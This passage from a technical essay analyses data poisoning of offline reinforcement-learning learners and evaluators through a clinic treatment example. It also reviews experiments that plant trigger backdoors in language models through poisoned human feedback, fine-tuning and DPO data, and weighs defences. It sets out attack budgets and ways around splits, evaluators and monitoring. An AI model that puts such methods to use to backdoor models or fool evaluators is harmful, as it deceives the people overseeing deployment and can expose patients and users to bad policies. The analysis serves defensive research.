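Without the margin, the two attacks on the evaluator would take 50 and 51 flips. The margin adds 28 to the number of flips needed for a false approval and subtracts 28 from the number needed for a false rejection. Raising the confidence level to 99% widens the gap, to 84 flips for the approval and 17 for the rejection. A cautious approval rule thus makes it harder for a supplier to get a bad treatment adopted and easier for a rival to get a good one turned down.

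The same order holds if the attacker can only add records, and also if the clinic has ten times as many records:

| Attacker's aim | Rewards flipped | Records added instead | Rewards flipped with ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner prefers B | 51 | 98 | 501 |
| B approved against 0.60 | 78 | 207 | 587 |
| A rejected against 0.50 | 23 | 43 | 414 |

Adding records is less efficient because each addition also enlarges the file. With ten times the data, the margin shrinks to 0.017, and all three attacks need about 500 flips. The large differences in the first column are therefore due to the small file size.

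Poisoning the learner with 51 flips gets B proposed, but an unpoisoned evaluator would almost never approve it against 0.60, because a treatment with a true success rate of 0.50 would need 328 successes in 500 clean records. Poisoning the evaluator with 78 flips gets B approved, but only if someone submits it. An outside supplier can submit B directly. An attacker who can't must also poison the learner, which takes 129 flips in total if the learner and evaluator use separate files of this size.

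In return, the attacker who poisons the evaluator affects more than one candidate. Suppose a policy gives B to a share $q$ of patients and A to the rest. After the 78 flips, the evaluator overestimates its value by

$$0.156\,q$$

so it overrates every policy that uses B at all. It also ranks them in the wrong order, because the policies that use B most now get the highest scores.

### When one record counts for many

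Each record of B in the example supplies 1/500 of the estimate, so no single flip matters much. Importance weights remove that protection. Suppose that one of B's failures has a weight of 250 and the other 499 records have a weight of 1, and that the evaluator uses weighted importance sampling with the same margin of 0.055. Flipping only that failure changes the estimate from

$$\frac{250}{749}=0.33\qquad\text{to}\qquad\frac{500}{749}=0.67$$

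The lower bound rises to 0.61, so B passes the 0.60 standard after one flip instead of 78. An attacker would still need 51 flips against a learner that counts every record equally. False approval, which required the most flips of the three attacks, now requires the fewest.

The weighted test that Ozisik and Thomas attacked failed after one added trajectory for the same reason. In their test with ordinary importance sampling, the margin alone was enough to reject almost any policy, so a false rejection needed no attack. More data also helps less when weights are large. With ten times as many records, the attack on that test would take about three times as many additions, while the attack on the learner takes about ten times as many flips.

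The reversal depends on how the learner works. A learner that uses importance weights has the same weakness as the evaluator. Capping the weights would limit the damage but would also underrate good policies. An analyst could also check the effective sample size. In this example, the 500 records carry about as much information as nine equally weighted ones, which is a good reason to distrust the estimate even if nobody has tampered with the data.

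### One dataset for training and evaluation

If the clinic uses one file both to choose a treatment and to evaluate it, the attacker can get B proposed and approved with 78 flips instead of 129. Those flips raise B's success rate in the file to 0.656, which is high enough for the learner to choose B over A and for the evaluator to approve it.

The usual advice is to split the data into a training set and a validation set. *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes this procedure for health care. Analysts learn several candidate policies from the training set and rank them by their estimated value on the validation set. Splitting guards against policies that look good only because the learner fitted chance patterns in the training data. The procedure assumes that both sets follow the same distribution, which still holds if an attacker edits the file before the split.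 Both sets then contain the same kind of false records, so agreement between them is not evidence that either is genuine.

If the clinic divides its altered file at random into equal halves, the evaluation half has only 250 records of B, so the margin grows to 0.077 and B needs 170 successes in that half. About 90 flips in the whole file give the attacker a roughly even chance of getting B proposed and approved. Splitting raises the number of flips needed from 78 to about 90, and only because the evaluator has less data.

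The result is different if the attacker arrives after the split and can reach only the training half. Twenty-six flips are enough to make the learner prefer B, but the evaluation half still shows 125 successes in 250, so the evaluator rejects B. The evaluator is protected because the attacker cannot reach its half of the data, which random division alone does not ensure.

Random division does hinder an attack that depends on a very rare record. *Data-Efficient Pipeline for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Limited Data* (2022) analyses an honest version of this problem, in which the best policy depends on an episode with an unusually high return. The learner has to see that episode to find the policy, and the evaluator has to see another one like it to approve the policy. A single such episode can never do both. An attacker who plants false episodes faces the same difficulty, but can solve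 it by planting several copies. If each of $k$ copies is equally likely to land in either half, the chance that both halves receive at least one is

$$1-2^{\,1-k}$$

which is 75% for three copies and 97% for six.

Splitting also has a drawback on clean data. *Design and Evaluation of Personalized Free Trials* (2020) studied how to choose a free trial for each customer. One method used half of the data to group customers and the other half to estimate how each group responded. It produced worse policies than the same method without the split, because each stage had half as many records to learn from.

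Benchmarks have the same problem. In the BenchDoor experiments, keeping training and test data apart gave no protection when the attacker had put the same hint in both.

### The closest experiments

In an early experiment, Rando and Tramèr used one poisoned set of human preferences throughout the training of a language model (*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, 2023). They simulated a malicious annotator who adds a trigger word to some prompts and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. A reward model trained on clean data scored the safer answer higher in 73% of test pairs. Poisoning 0.5% of the conversations (212) cut that to about 40% when the trigger was present. The language model trained on the reward model's scores gave harmful answers in response to the trigger only when at least 5% of the conversations were poisoned.

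In this experiment, corrupting the evaluator took about a tenth as much poison as corrupting the policy. That ratio probably does not hold generally. The policy learned mainly from the reward model's scores, so most of the poison had to affect the evaluator before it could affect the policy. The two thresholds also measure different things, since a reward model can misrank most pairs without producing scores consistent enough to retrain a language model. With two passes through the data instead of one, the attack worked at 3% poisoning, although the backdoor was weaker. Neither corruption was visible in ordinary use. The reward model kept its accuracy on clean test pairs even with 10% poisoning, and the language model's answers to ordinary prompts stayed as harmless as before.

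Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, came closer to an equal-budget test. They trained language models in stages, starting with supervised fine-tuning, and poisoned the stages separately and together. In one version the second stage was DPO. The table gives results for a model with 1.7 billion parameters:

| Fine-tuning examples poisoned | DPO pairs poisoned | Harmful answers with the trigger |
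|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

The second and third rows use the same total of 1.5%, and dividing it between the stages worked slightly better. But the percentages refer to files of different sizes. The fine-tuning share applies only to 4,500 examples of refusals, so 0.5% is about 22 examples. The preference file has about 42,500 pairs by Rando and Tramèr's counts, so 1% is about 425 pairs if Sanderson and colleagues used all of it. The divided attack would then have needed about 450 poisoned examples, compared with about 640 for the attack on DPO alone. The advantage of dividing the poison is therefore larger when measured in examples than in the paper's percentages.

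Both of those stages train the policy directly. In another version, Sanderson and colleagues replaced DPO with a reward model and reinforcement learning. Poisoning 2% of the refusal examples had almost no effect once the model had gone through clean reinforcement learning. Poisoning 5% of the reward model's data also had almost no effect on its own. The two attacks together largely succeeded in the bigger models, but not in the smallest one. Poisoning the refusal examples had apparently left a weakness that clean reinforcement learning hid and training with a poisoned reward model brought back.

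Rando and Tramèr, by contrast, say that their attack works even with clean fine-tuning data. The two teams used different models, and neither paper establishes why a poisoned reward model was enough in one case but not in the other.

In a further test, Sanderson and colleagues put clean DPO between the poisoned fine-tuning and the poisoned reward model. This removed most of the backdoor before the last stage, and the reward model could not revive it. A backdoor planted during DPO, however, survived into the last stage.

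Sanderson and colleagues counted harmful answers to triggered prompts. No evaluator decided whether to accept or reject the finished model, so their results do not show how often a bad model would be approved. They point out that testing one stage at a time makes each attacker look negligible, which is a good argument for evaluating the whole sequence.

*Adversarially-Robust TD Learning with Markovian Data* studies how to estimate a policy's value when each reward has a small chance of being false. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) studies how a learner finds the best policy under the same kind of corruption, with no limit on the size of the false rewards. Each paper proposes a method that tolerates the corruption. Neither applies an approval rule, so the theory does not show whether the learner's choice or the evaluator's verdict would change first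 as the share of false rewards increased.

### Safeguards against both routes

Most defences protect only the policy or only the evaluator. Wu and colleagues use votes to certify a policy's actions, but this does not show whether the evaluator is sound. Sanderson and colleagues note that replacing a reward model with a program that checks answers prevents attacks through preference labels, but other researchers have planted backdoors in models trained with a checker that had not been tampered with. Four broader measures offer some protection against both kinds of poisoning.

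**Separate custody** means that one group trains the policy and another collects and stores the evaluation data, so that a single intrusion cannot reach both. A fairly small clean set can catch a clearly bad policy. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) assumes that a defender has 250 examples guaranteed to be clean. With 250 honest records of each treatment, the clinic would almost never approve B against a standard of 0.60. But it would approve A against 0.50 only about 76% of the time, compared with 98% with 500 records. A smaller protected set causes more false rejections, while a larger one leaves less data for training. Separate custody fails if both groups receive data from the same faulty source, such as a tampered glucose monitor, and it won't reveal a backdoor whose trigger is missing from the clean data.

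**Records of provenance.** A provenance record shows who created each entry, when, and who has changed it since. Combined with cryptographic hashes, it would reveal all the flips in the clinic's file if the attacker made them after the original entries. Someone has to maintain these records at every source, and strict checks also throw out data with harmless changes, which would have included more than 40% of the images in LAION-400M. Provenance does not reveal that a label was false when it was first entered. The malicious annotator in Rando and Tramèr's experiment is authorized to enter labels, so the record would correctly show only where each false label came from. Rando and Tramèr suggest having one person write the prompt and another rank the answers, so that no single annotator controls both. Provenance is more useful after someone has caught the annotator, because the developer can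 then find that person's other labels and retrain without them.

The clinic can test the new policy in a fresh trial, recording what happens to new patients. This avoids importance weights, and false entries in the old file cannot affect the result. But new patients bear the risk, and *Design and Evaluation of Personalized Free Trials* points out that testing every policy in the field is infeasible when there are many. If the clinic tries only the policies that passed the first evaluation, it will catch false approvals but miss false rejections. To find those, it would also have to try some rejected policies, most of which probably deserved rejection.

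A trial can also miss a backdoor. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) added a small red patch to some of the images in which the recorded action was to press the gas pedal, then trained policies to imitate the recorded actions. A small share of poisoned data gave the attacker almost complete control whenever the patch appeared. Yet in ordinary test runs, the average reward stayed roughly the same until more than 70–80% of the data was poisoned.

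**Staged deployment** limits how many people a bad policy can harm before anyone notices. The clinic first gives the approved policy to a few patients and expands its use only if the results hold up. If B has wrongly passed a standard of 0.60, the Hoeffding margin takes about 150 patients to shrink to 0.1, the difference between B's true success rate and the standard. By then B will have caused about 15 more failures than a treatment that met the standard. Checking after every patient would require a wider margin and so more patients. Staged deployment doesn't stop an attacker with a backdoor from waiting until the policy is in full use, and it can't rescue a good policy that the evaluator rejected, because that policy never reaches the first stage.

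Monitoring results are also evaluation data, so an attacker who still has access to the clinic's records could make B appear to meet the standard over those 150 patients by changing about 15 outcomes.
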